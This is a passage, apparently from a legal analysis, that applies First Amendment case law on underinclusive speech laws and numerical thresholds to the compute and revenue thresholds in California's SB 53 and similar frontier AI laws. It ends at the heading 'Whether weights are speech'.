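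Williams-Yulee also objected that the rule covered milder requests. Whatever Florida could do about a judge who asks a lawyer for money face to face, she argued, a letter to the general public put no pressure on anybody. Roberts agreed that some requests are more troubling than others, but he refused to exempt the milder ones. A mass mailing might go to every lawyer with a case before the court, for instance, and judges would have to sort acceptable letters from unacceptable ones. Florida had reasonably decided that all personal requests carry some of the danger. According to Justia's *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), a rule must be narrowly tailored, but it need not be "perfectly tailored."

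A state with a compute threshold can use both passages. It can cite the "one fell swoop" passage to explain why the law imposes no duties for a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, and the passage on milder cases to explain why it imposes so many for a mediocre model trained on 2 × 10^26. The second passage is more discouraging for the company with the chatbot, because it suggests that a court may decline to separate the worst cases from the mild ones even under strict scrutiny. The company would answer that Roberts saw some danger in every personal request, whereas its model poses none. The state would then have to argue again that nobody can know this before the tests.

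The dissenters thought Roberts had reviewed Florida's rule too leniently. Justice Scalia wrote that the majority applied only "the appearance of strict scrutiny." *The Significance of the Supreme Court's Williams-Yulee Decision Upholding Florida's Regulation*, from the UC Davis School of Law, quotes his remark and also finds the Court "quite tolerant of underinclusiveness." Justice Alito called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag," since it covered even mass mailings and requests to people who would never have a case before the candidate. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, counts the decision as only the third in which the Supreme Court upheld a speech restriction under strict scrutiny.

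These criticisms would have limited force against a state that relies on the case under intermediate scrutiny. The dissenters objected that the reasoning was too lenient for strict scrutiny, but it could still be sound under *Ward*'s less demanding test. A developer would do better to argue that judges are a special case, because the opinion depends on the differences between judges and other elected officials, and companies that train AI models have little in common with either.

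### Newsracks, lawn signs and cartoons

In 1989 Cincinnati allowed two companies to distribute free magazines, mostly advertisements, from 62 newsracks on public property. A year later it revoked their permits for the sake of safe and attractive streets. It relied on an old ordinance against commercial handbills, which did not apply to newspapers, so newspaper racks stayed. The city was therefore trying to remove three or four percent of the 1,500 to 2,000 racks on public property.

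The companies won 6–3 in *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993). Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, agreed with the lower courts that removing 62 racks would bring only a small benefit. The city argued that removing any rack improved the sidewalks a little, but a rack of advertisements is no uglier than a rack of newspapers and no more likely to trip a pedestrian, so the city had no good reason to pick these 62. It had passed its ordinance long before anyone worried about newsracks, apparently to prevent litter. Because the city had never tried to regulate the size, shape, appearance or number of the racks, Stevens concluded that it had not "carefully calculated" the costs and benefits of the burden on speech.

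*Discovery Network* is probably the most threatening of these cases for a compute threshold, because the companies won without strict scrutiny. The Court applied the standard from *Fox*, the housewares case, which requires only a reasonable fit. A developer could therefore try to make the newsrack argument by showing that models above 10^26 operations are a small fraction of the capable models in use. However, counting newsracks is a fair way to measure the problem because one rack does about as much harm as another. If one model in fifty could help a novice make a pathogen, a law that covered only that model would cover most of the danger.

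The *Ladue* case began in December 1990, when Margaret Gilleo put up a sign on her lawn in suburban St. Louis that read "Say No to War in the Persian Gulf, Call Congress Now." The sign disappeared, and someone knocked down its replacement. When she went to the police, they told her that the city of Ladue prohibited such signs. After she won a preliminary injunction, the city replaced its ordinance with one that banned all signs except those in ten categories. Homeowners could put up "for sale" signs and small signs identifying the residence, and businesses, churches, schools and gas stations had their own exceptions. By then Gilleo had moved her protest to a paper sign in a second-story window, which the new ordinance also prohibited.

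Ladue had a reasonable explanation for its exemptions. Few houses are for sale at any time and the city had few businesses or churches, so their signs could not multiply the way political signs might. The Supreme Court assumed this explanation was valid but unanimously ruled for Gilleo because the ordinance restricted too much speech, closing off a cheap and distinctive way for people to speak from their own homes. The exemptions still weakened the city's case. Stevens wrote that exemptions can "diminish the credibility" of a government's reasons for restricting speech, and that Ladue's showed it had already decided some messages mattered more than the city's appearance.

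In City of Ladue v. Gilleo, Justice Stevens explained why the Court did not rest its decision on the sign ban's exemptions. Ladue could have cured the unequal treatment by repealing them all, and Gilleo still could not have displayed her sign. A developer that challenges SB 53 for leaving out smaller models runs the same risk, because the Legislature could respond by covering those models too.

The Supreme Court treated a gap in a law most harshly in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had prohibited the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted games for their content. The state relied on psychological studies, chiefly by Craig Anderson, that linked violent games to aggression. Scalia thought the studies showed correlation at best.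 Even if they were right, the effects were, by Anderson's own testimony, about the same size as those of television violence. Anderson had also found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played games rated suitable for all ages or looked at a picture of a gun.

California had not restricted any of those, so Scalia called its law "wildly underinclusive." He considered that "alone enough to defeat it," because a gap that large raised serious doubts about whether the state was pursuing its stated interest or simply disfavored video games. He found another gap in the provision that let a child have any game if a parent, aunt or uncle approved, without requiring proof that the adult was a relative. He wrote that this "is not how one addresses a serious social problem" if the games were as dangerous as California claimed.

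The video game industry in *Brown* already had a voluntary rating system that kept many minors from buying violent games, and Scalia held that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of further progress. Developers who already publish system cards would make the same argument against a law requiring them to. Scalia also refused to let California rely on a legislature's prediction of harm, because the precedent for deferring to such predictions involved a content-neutral law under intermediate scrutiny. Nobody has proved that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, so a state defending a compute threshold needs that deference and probably wouldn't get it under strict scrutiny.

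*Brown* and *Williams-Yulee* both applied strict scrutiny, so the level of review doesn't explain why California lost and Florida won. The better explanation is that Florida could say why the speech it left alone was less harmful than the speech it restricted. A request from a judge affects public confidence differently than a request from a committee does. California's own expert had testified that cartoons and games had similar effects, and Cincinnati could not say why one kind of newsrack was worse than the other. On this reading, the amount of speech a law leaves out matters less than whether the government can point to a difference connected to the harm. The dissenters in *Williams-Yulee* would say that Roberts accepted a weak distinction, and a stricter court might have asked Florida for evidence of it.

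### TikTok and the review sites

The law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. It also let the President designate other apps that a foreign adversary controlled, after finding that they posed a significant threat to national security. This general category covered only companies whose apps let users create and share content and had more than a million monthly active users. It excluded any company that operated an app meant mainly for product reviews, business reviews or travel information.

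TikTok argued that these limits undermined the government's main justification, which was to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data. A shopping or review app can collect as much data as a video app, so TikTok questioned why Congress would exempt those apps if it cared about data.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument in a short paragraph. It repeated the "one fell swoop" passage from *Williams-Yulee* and that opinion's statement that the First Amendment contains "no freestanding underinclusiveness limitation." It contrasted the case with *Brown*, where California had given no persuasive reason for singling out video games. Congress had good reasons to single out TikTok, which had more than 170 million American users, collected extensive data about them and had a parent company subject to Chinese law. The principle that Florida had used under strict scrutiny therefore also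 applies under intermediate scrutiny, the level that matters most for a compute threshold.

TikTok v. Garland is of limited use to a state defending its thresholds. The Court did not approve the law's threshold of a million users, because TikTok was far above it and the law covered TikTok by name. Because the law named TikTok, the Court also did not decide whether the exclusion for review sites was content-based. SB 53 names no company, and its heavier duties apply to a large frontier developer only because the developer crossed general thresholds for compute and revenue. A court therefore could not treat those thresholds as irrelevant to the developer's case.

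The Court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. It deferred to Congress partly because the subject was national security and foreign policy, where a state legislature has a weaker claim to deference. But it held that legislators may act on a reasonable prediction, even though no one had shown that China had taken data from TikTok. That reasoning would help California defend a law aimed at catastrophes that have not happened. The Court treated TikTok's scale as one of the characteristics that justified different treatment, which offers some support for laws that start with the largest companies.

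Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, admitted he did not know whether the law would work, since China might simply replace one surveillance app with another. He still voted to uphold it because the problem appeared real and the government had spent years exploring alternatives.

### The gaps around 10^26 operations

A court would consider whether a compute threshold favors anyone's views, and on its face it does not. In *TikTok*, the Court thought it significant that the company could not escape the law by changing what it said. Likewise, a developer cannot escape SB 53 by changing its model's output. But the legislatures did prefer some speakers. California wanted to spare smaller companies, and New York exempted universities for academic research. Under the precedents applied in *TikTok*, courts apply strict scrutiny to a preference among speakers when it reflects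 a preference about content. Sparing small companies the cost of compliance is an economic reason, so it should usually avoid strict scrutiny, although the precedents on laws that burden only large publishers make this less certain.

The state would have more trouble showing that the models its law leaves out are less dangerous than the ones it covers. Its explanation for the compute threshold resembles Florida's: it regulated the largest models first because they are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. That explanation depends on evidence that small models are less dangerous. If they turn out to be about equally dangerous, the threshold of 10^26 operations starts to resemble Cincinnati's distinction between two kinds of newsrack.

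Some of the other omissions are harder to defend. The states want to prevent biological attacks but left out the specialized biology models that Executive Order 14110 had covered. A state could answer that such a model is of little use to a novice, whereas a general chatbot can explain each step in plain language, but it would need evidence for this. New York would also have to explain why it dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act. A challenger would ask what the state learned in three months that showed they were safer. New York probably wanted to match California's law, which is a sensible reason but is unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

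The revenue threshold has the weakest connection to danger. A company with revenue just under the line does not have to write a safety framework, however dangerous its model is, while a company just over it does. The state would have to defend the difference by arguing that a large company can more easily bear the cost of writing a framework. That is a reason to burden fewer speakers, and Roberts was willing to credit Florida for leaving more speech free. But a court following *Ladue* might treat the exemption as a sign that the state will accept some catastrophic risk to save companies money, which would make its interest look less urgent than it claims.

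Whether the law still achieves enough depends on which catastrophe the court considers. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one capable model and will look for the least guarded. If a model below the threshold can do the job, duties on the models above it may do little more than send that person to the unregulated one. The threshold matters less if the danger is a model escaping its developer's control and only the most advanced models can do this. A law that covers those models then addresses nearly all of the problem, however many weaker models it leaves out. The state could therefore defend the law against a charge of underinclusiveness more easily for some of its listed harms than for others.

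Even the poor answer might satisfy the first of *Ward*'s two requirements, since the public learns something about the largest models from published frameworks, regardless of what happens below the threshold. *Discovery Network* suggests a limit to this argument, because Cincinnati could also say that 62 fewer racks was better than nothing. A state has a stronger case if it can show that it chose its initial threshold deliberately and kept reviewing it. California's annual review would help show this, unless the Legislature ignored the Department of Technology's recommendation of a lower threshold year after year.

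Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover the rival with the dangerous model, but it would also cover more models that pose no threat, and their developers could then argue that the law covers too much. The company with the mediocre chatbot would still have to write its framework.

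## Court rulings on laws that apply above a number

A developer just above any compute threshold can ask why the number isn't a little higher. Courts have heard the same complaint for decades about other speech laws that apply above a set number of dollars, cable channels, newspaper copies or monthly visitors. None of those cases involved training compute, but several involved revenue or something close to it.

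### Donors, cable channels and adult websites

In 1974, after Watergate, Congress strengthened its campaign finance law. A political committee had to record the name and address of anyone who gave it more than $10. For anyone who gave more than $100 in a year, it also had to report the donor's name, occupation and place of business to the government, which made the report public. A group of candidates, parties and activists argued that $100 was too little to corrupt a politician.

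In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny, a standard for compelled disclosure that requires a substantial relation between the information and an important government interest. The Court easily found that relation because disclosure tells voters who is backing a candidate, discourages corruption, and helps officials enforce limits on donations.

The justices conceded that the thresholds were low, that they might deter some people from contributing, and that Congress seemed to have copied them from disclosure laws dating back to 1910 without much thought about the right level. They upheld the thresholds anyway because they would not require Congress to prove that it had chosen "the highest reasonable threshold," and they could not say, on the record before them, that the figures were "wholly without rationality." Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point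 because he thought it extravagant to suppose that a contribution of $10 or $100 could corrupt anyone in 1976.

The 10^26 figure has a similar history, since three state legislatures took it from a presidential order. Under *Buckley*, a state can borrow a number without explaining it well. The opinion also upheld a $1,000 limit on donations and adopted an appeals court's remark that judges have "no scalpel to probe" whether $2,000 would have worked as well. The same reasoning defeats a developer's argument that the threshold should be 1.1 × 10^26 instead.

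However, the Court applied the "wholly without rationality" test only to the choice of number. It had already decided, under a stricter standard, that publishing donors' names served the government's purposes. A state that wants the same leniency for a 10^26 threshold must first justify the duties that the threshold triggers.

In *Buckley*, the Court refused to exempt all minor parties from disclosure, but said that a party could be exempted if it showed a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats, harassment or reprisals. The exception depends on unusual harm from publication, so a developer couldn't qualify by showing that its model is safe. A developer would have a better argument if publishing its safety framework would show thieves how its defenses work, but SB 53 already lets developers redact for security reasons.

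The Court examined the numbers much more closely in the cable television cases. In 1992 Congress required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that cable operators would drop the stations they competed with for advertising. The duty grew with the size of the system. Systems with no more than 12 channels and 300 subscribers were largely exempt. Those with no more than 12 channels but more than 300 subscribers had to carry three commercial stations, and those with more than 12 channels had to set aside up to a third of their channels.

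The Supreme Court held in 1994 that these rules were content-neutral and subject to intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back for evidence about how much trouble broadcasters were in and how much cable operators would lose. After eighteen months of fact-finding that produced tens of thousands of pages, the Court upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), known as *Turner II*.

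Justice Kennedy noted that 94.5 percent of the 11,628 cable systems had not dropped any programming to make room for broadcasters, and that the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services. He measured the law's burden by the 5,880 channels that broadcast stations had gained because of it. He did not count the other 30,006 channels they occupied, because cable operators had carried those stations voluntarily before 1992. Most of the stations on the 5,880 channels would have lost their place without the law, so the same number also approximated its benefit. Kennedy therefore found the burden "congruent to the benefits it affords" and the law narrowly tailored.

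Justice O'Connor dissented. She thought the count of added stations did not show how many would have been in financial danger without the law, which was the problem Congress claimed to be solving.

A court could apply Kennedy's method to SB 53 fairly directly. It would set aside the system cards that developers already publish, as Kennedy set aside the 30,006 channels, and count only the reports and frameworks that exist because of the statute. This would help the state by making the burden look smaller. But in the cable case, every channel that an operator lost went to a broadcaster, so the burden and the benefit were equal almost by definition. Under SB 53, requiring a framework from a developer with a harmless model is certainly a burden, but the state would have to show separately that the framework benefits anyone.

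The most recent of these rulings concerns a 2023 Texas law that requires a commercial website to check visitors' ages if more than one-third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Penalties can reach $10,000 a day. A site just over the threshold must check the age even of an adult who wants to see only the harmless two-thirds. A large social network can carry far more pornography in total without having to check ages, as long as the share stays at or below one-third. The statute doesn't specify whether to measure that share in files, minutes or page views.

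The majority in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) accepted Texas's one-third threshold for sexual material on a website. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that Texas could reasonably consider sites with a higher proportion of such material worse for children to visit. He did not require the state to produce a study showing that one-third was the right fraction or to count the sites above and below it. If a court reviewed a threshold of 10^26 operations in the same way, the state would need only a plausible reason to think that models above it are generally riskier.

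A developer could answer that Texas was regulating material it may keep from children, and that Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny because the burden on adults was incidental to that power. There is no comparable category of AI safety documents that a state has always been able to demand.

### Taxes on the largest newspapers

The Court has been far less willing to uphold laws that single out the biggest speakers. In 1934 Louisiana imposed a two percent tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers and magazines that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen newspapers owed the tax, while their competitors, four dailies with slightly lower circulation and about 120 weeklies, paid nothing.

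The publishers of the thirteen newspapers sued, and in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936) a unanimous Supreme Court struck the tax down. Justice Sutherland called the form of the tax "in itself suspicious" because it depended on a paper's circulation rather than its advertising sales. He concluded that its plain purpose was to penalize a selected group of newspapers and reduce their circulation. His opinion left out the political background, which appears in a later decision. All but one of the thirteen papers had opposed Huey Long, the senator who controlled the state, and a circular sent to legislators had described the measure as a tax on lying.

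Under *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), a challenger relying on *Grosjean* does not have to prove a bad motive. This matters to AI developers because nobody has accused California of writing SB 53 to punish them for hostile chatbot output. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. That left 11 publishers, who produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, to pay the whole tax. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of it.

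Justice O'Connor accepted that there was no sign of attempted censorship. The tax was still unconstitutional, both because it singled out the press and because so few newspapers paid it. She wrote that an exemption that leaves such a small group to pay makes a tax look like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers."

She reasoned that a legislature that wants to raise a tax on every business must answer to every business, which keeps the tax tolerable. If only eleven publishers pay, the legislature can increase their burden, or threaten to, without much resistance. The newspapers know this and may soften their coverage. The danger exists even if nobody has yet abused the power and the current legislators mean well.

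The tax's small size did not matter to the majority. Justice Rehnquist noted in dissent that the Star would have owed about three times as much under Minnesota's ordinary sales tax, from which newspaper sales were exempt. The majority replied that courts are poorly equipped to compare tax burdens, and that the threat of worse treatment can affect a newspaper even if the state never carries it out.

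SB 53's revenue threshold has some of the features that bothered O'Connor. It puts the expensive duties on a small group of companies selected by size, and a legislature could tighten those duties without affecting anyone else in the state. California's main reason for the threshold also resembles one that failed for Minnesota. Minnesota had said that its exemption made the tax fairer to small publishers, but O'Connor doubted this because the state gave no such relief to small businesses in general.

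On that last point California has a better record, because its consumer privacy and climate disclosure laws also exempt most companies with low revenue. The burden is different too. A percentage tax takes the same share from a small newspaper as from a large one, so fairness hardly requires an exemption. A safety framework takes roughly the same work to write whether a company earns $5 million or $5 billion, and the smaller company may have no one to write it. A revenue threshold is a more natural response to that kind of burden.

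Later decisions also narrowed the newspaper cases. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court upheld an Arkansas sales tax that applied to cable television but not to newspapers. The tax covered about 100 cable systems with varied programming, so the justices saw little risk that the state was punishing particular ideas. In the first *Turner* decision (1994), the Court distinguished *Minneapolis Star* because the cable rules applied to nearly every system in the country. It added that a government may treat one group of speakers differently if a special characteristic of the group justifies it.

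The state would cite the ability to train frontier models as the special characteristic. That ability explains the compute threshold well enough but the revenue threshold less well, because two companies can train equally capable models while only one has $500 million in sales. The number of companies SB 53 covers is closer to Minnesota's 11 publishers than to Arkansas's 100 cable systems. A court might excuse the small number if almost no other companies train models of that size, because a law that covers nearly every member of a small industry has not singled out a few.

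In *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reviewed a state law that protects employees who skip meetings about their employer's religious or political opinions. Tallman (2026) explained for the panel that strict scrutiny applied because the law depended on both the subject under discussion and whose opinion it was. A company's opinions cannot be inferred from its revenue. A developer relying on the newspaper cases would therefore have to argue that selecting companies by size is dangerous in itself. *Minneapolis Star* supports that argument for newspapers, but no Supreme Court decision has extended it to technology companies.

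The revenue threshold would probably survive this comparison under intermediate scrutiny. The developer's best chance of defeating it would be evidence that legislators adjusted the figure to include or spare a particular company.

### Donor lists from 60,000 charities

The next case also involved a dollar threshold, but the threshold had almost nothing to do with the result. The IRS requires many charities to list donors who gave more than $5,000 in a year. California's Attorney General required charities that raised money in the state to file the same list with his office so that he could investigate fraud. The requirement applied to nearly all of the roughly 60,000 charities that renewed their registrations each year.

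Two conservative groups objected that their donors would face harassment if the lists became public. The state promised to keep the lists confidential, but the groups found that the Attorney General's office had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them on its public website.

The trial judge noted that the Attorney General's office had used a donor list in five of about 540 investigations over ten years. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), Chief Justice Roberts held for six justices that the requirement was unconstitutional in every application. He saw a "dramatic mismatch" between the state's interest in catching fraud and a rule that collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities in advance. The Attorney General could have requested the list from a charity he was investigating. Roberts thought the state's real reason for collecting every list was convenience,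 and he repeated *McCullen*'s point that convenience is not enough.

He also held that under exacting scrutiny a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive means, which settled a question *Buckley* had left open. After this decision, a state can rely on *Buckley*'s loose language only for the number itself.

The $5,000 donation threshold received little attention in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. The defect was that California required too broad a class of charities to report their donors. Raising the threshold to $10,000 would have spared many donors, but the state would still have collected donor lists from about 60,000 charities and used very few of them.

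The decision threatens some of the duties in frontier AI laws. Large frontier developers must send California quarterly summaries of their internal-use risks whether or not anyone suspects a problem. If the state never acts on these summaries, a developer could repeat the 540-and-five argument within a few years. Incident reports are easier to defend because a company files one only after an incident, which makes them similar to the targeted request that Roberts preferred.

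The state has two good answers. First, the rule for charities exposed private individuals who had only given money, and courts have protected membership and donor lists since Southern states tried to obtain the NAACP's in the 1950s. A corporation's summary of its own risk assessment doesn't expose individuals in that way. Second, the state could explain why it needs the summaries before anything goes wrong. Fraud investigators can ask for a donor list after a complaint and lose little by waiting, but if the state first asked how a developer had assessed the risk after a catastrophe had killed more than 50 people, it would be too late to prevent those deaths.

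### Visitors, users and the platform laws

Lawmakers who regulate the internet often start with the largest platforms, and lower courts have reviewed several laws that do so. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required online platforms to publish details about political advertisements, including who had paid and how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. The law covered sites and apps with at least 100,000 unique monthly visitors from the United States. The threshold was low enough to include regional newspapers, and several newspaper publishers sued.

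The newspapers won at the Fourth Circuit in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). Judge Wilkinson found that Maryland's law failed even under exacting scrutiny. The law regulated paid advertisements but not the free social network posts that Russian operatives had relied on heavily, and Maryland had no evidence that the operatives had bought advertisements on newspaper sites. The court ruled only on the law as applied to these newspapers and left open how it might apply to a social network.

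The low threshold of 100,000 visitors helped produce the bad fit, because a threshold in the tens of millions would have left out most newspapers, although Wilkinson did not say that the number was too low. A court considering a threshold of 10^26 operations could reason the same way, by looking at which developers the threshold covers and asking whether there is evidence of danger from companies like them.

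Two years later, Florida and Texas set much higher thresholds in their content moderation and disclosure laws, which reached the Supreme Court in *Moody*. Florida's law covered social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide, and it originally exempted any company that owned a large theme park. Texas set its threshold at 50 million monthly users in the United States.

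The trial judge in Florida counted the size requirement against the state. He reasoned that companies above and below it did the same thing, so the law discriminated between otherwise identical speakers, as it did between companies with and without theme parks. In the Texas case, the trade associations suing the state noted that legislators had rejected a lower threshold of 25 million users, which might have included smaser sites popular with conservatives. That rejection suggested that legislators had picked the number with particular companies in mind, which was the closest either case came to *Grosjean*.

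In 2022 the appeals courts reached opposite results. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's law because it interfered with the platforms' editorial choices, but declined to apply strict scrutiny to the entire statute. It let most of the disclosure rules stand but blocked a duty to give users a thorough explanation for each removal. That duty would have been very burdensome for platforms that remove millions of posts, and because of the size threshold, the law applied to exactly the companies with the heaviest burden. By contrast, the duties in SB 53 grow with the number of frontier models a company releases, which is usually a handful a year.

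The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law. It accepted that the state could start with the largest platforms because their market power and hold over users gave them unusual control over what people could say to one another.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) vacated both appeals court judgments, so neither now binds any court. Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected the Fifth Circuit's central idea that removing posts is not expression. She offered no view on the thresholds of 50 million users or $100 million in revenue. A state can still use the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about size as an argument.

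### Climate reports above $1 billion and $500 million

The closest recent case involves two California climate disclosure laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 253, which requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. A companion law, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53, to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them.

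Governor Newsom signed California's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261, in October 2023. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) puts the maximum fine under SB 253 at $500,000 per reporting year.

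SB 253 uses three standard categories of emissions, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its vehicles and boilers. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions up and down its supply chain, including those from suppliers making parts and customers using the product. Companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2 from 2026 and would have had to add Scope 3 in 2027.

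The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups challenged SB 253 and SB 261 in court in 2024. Judge Otis Wright of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in his *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. The appeals court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* by two votes to one on 9 November 2026, a day before the first emissions reports were due.

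Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion divided the laws according to the kind of speech they required. It treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations that matter to potential investors and lenders. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the opinion's comparison of these reports to "product warnings in capital markets." Companies don't have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

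These reports likely passed intermediate scrutiny. The panel did not decide whether they qualified for *Zauderer*, a more lenient standard for factual disclosures named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, the panel accepted the state's interests in informing investors, reducing emissions and preventing misleading speech.

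The business groups argued that California could have burdened less speech by limiting the law to publicly traded companies or by estimating the emissions itself. The majority rejected both alternatives. WilmerHale notes that the majority also credited studies that found emissions fell by about seven to eight percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

The proposal to cover only public companies is the closest the case comes to a dispute over a threshold. The panel was willing to leave private companies in the class, such as one with $2 billion in revenue. Covering such a company might seem unnecessary if the aim is to inform investors, because the public can't buy its shares, but California had argued that lenders and insurers could use the information too. The panel's position helps a state that defends a compute threshold, since SB 53 also covers some companies for which the state's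 reason is weaker than for others.

The majority held, however, that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech because they concern the conduct of independent suppliers and customers. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement likely failed. The reports' link to investment decisions was "too attenuated," and the record contained no evidence that mandatory Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026). Companies would also have had to rely on estimates from third parties.

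All of SB 261 likely failed as well. The majority saw the reports the law requires as subjective, forward-looking judgments on a contested political question, and thought California could have encouraged companies to report voluntarily instead.

The accounts of the opinion describe no reasoning about the $1 billion or $500 million thresholds. The business groups had given the court little reason to discuss either figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025) quotes legislators who wanted to make the "biggest businesses" account publicly for their emissions, as evidence that California wanted to change how companies behave. It does not argue that a state may not single out large companies, and it cites neither *Grosjean* nor *Minneapolis Star*. *Sanchez* therefore leaves revenue thresholds in place without approving them.

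The laws' failures under strict scrutiny are also weaker evidence about fit than they seem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the court that California had not tried to defend its laws under that standard. The state had relied on its argument that the reports were commercial speech, and it had no developed alternative for the parts where it lost.

*Sanchez* suggests that the outcome for a frontier AI law may depend on which document the law requires. A release report gives facts about the company's own product, much as a Scope 1 report gives facts about its own emissions. A safety framework looks more like SB 261, since it requires a company to describe how it judges and manages catastrophes that may never happen. The state would reply that the framework records the company's own procedures for a product it sells, whereas SB 261 covers the effects of the world's climate on a business. Both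 descriptions are fair, and a court could accept either.

That distinction matters for the thresholds because it coincides with the revenue threshold. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must produce the frameworks and risk assessments. These duties are the most likely to draw strict scrutiny under *Sanchez*, and if they did, *Ward* would not govern them. Even if the framework counted as commercial speech, California would have no equivalent of the emissions studies. Nobody has measured whether publishing safety frameworks prevents catastrophes, and rare events are very hard to study this way.

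The ruling is not secure. National Law Review reports that Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253 because, in his view, emissions data does not become commercial speech merely because an investor might find it useful. If the full court agreed with him, it would remove the best precedent for compelled company-level reports. The majority also sent SB 253 back to Judge Wright to decide whether the rest of the law can stand without Scope 3. The statute has a clause meant to save the rest, but if Wright finds the parts inseparable, the reporting requirements that passed scrutiny could be blocked too.

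Petitions for the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case were due by 23 November 2026, unless the court extended the deadline. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* lists no petition, and its latest entry is the decision. The business groups or the state could also ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the trial on the merits has not happened yet.

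### When the number itself fails

Judges in these cases objected to the class of speakers the number covered, such as 11 publishers out of hundreds, or 60,000 charities of which a few were under investigation. They rarely objected to the exact figure, and in the two clearest exceptions the number was extremely low.

Vermont limited donations to state candidates to between $200 and $400 per election cycle, depending on the office. The Supreme Court struck down the limits in *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006). Justice Breyer's main opinion repeated that judges cannot determine the exact dollar amount at which to set a limit, but he saw signs that Vermont's limits were too low. They were the lowest in the country and well below any the Court had upheld, and because Vermont had not indexed them, inflation would make them stricter every year.

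In *Canyon Ferry Road Baptist Church v. Unsworth* (2009), the Ninth Circuit ruled on a Montana reporting requirement that began at zero dollars. The state had treated a church as a political committee after it let members sign a petition in its building and copy the forms on its photocopier. The court held that Montana could not require disclosure of contributions this small, because voters would learn almost nothing from it. It left the state to choose a higher threshold.

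A threshold of 10^26 operations is at the opposite extreme, since it exempts nearly every AI model in the world. *Randall*'s point about inflation could still be a problem, because as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that once covered only a few giant projects may come to cover ordinary ones. Breyer faulted Vermont for a limit that inflation tightened automatically, but California can at least point to its annual review.

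Judges may also have left the numbers alone because each one clearly tracked the harm. Nobody in *Buckley* doubted that a large donation creates more risk of corruption than a small one, and a site that is mostly pornography is plainly worse for children than one that has a little. The only question was where to draw the line, which judges readily leave to legislators. Training compute is an input to a model. A developer who could show that it poorly predicts what the model can do would be challenging the measure itself, and *Buckley*'s deference on where to draw the line would not answer that challenge.

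## First Amendment arguments and rulings on AI laws so far

Lawyers who write about AI laws don't agree on what speech those laws burden. In most of the cases about numerical lines, both sides agreed on this, whether the speech was a donor's name, a cable channel or a newspaper. An AI safety law might burden a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the model's outputs, the public's access to those outputs, or the developer that has to publish a report. Under *Ward*, a law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary, so a court must decide which of these count as burdened speech before it can apply the test.

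SB 53 doesn't stop the company with the mediocre chatbot from releasing the chatbot's weights, or forbid any answer the chatbot might give. If weights and outputs are the only speech involved, the law burdens almost no speech, and the number of harmless models above the threshold hardly matters. But the company also has to publish a safety framework and release reports. If a court counts those documents as speech, every harmless model above the threshold adds possibly useless paperwork to the burden.

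SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, could have kept a model off the market, so commentators in 2024 argued mainly about model weights and outputs. Developers' reports became more important to the debate after California enacted laws that mostly require publication.

### Whether weights are speech

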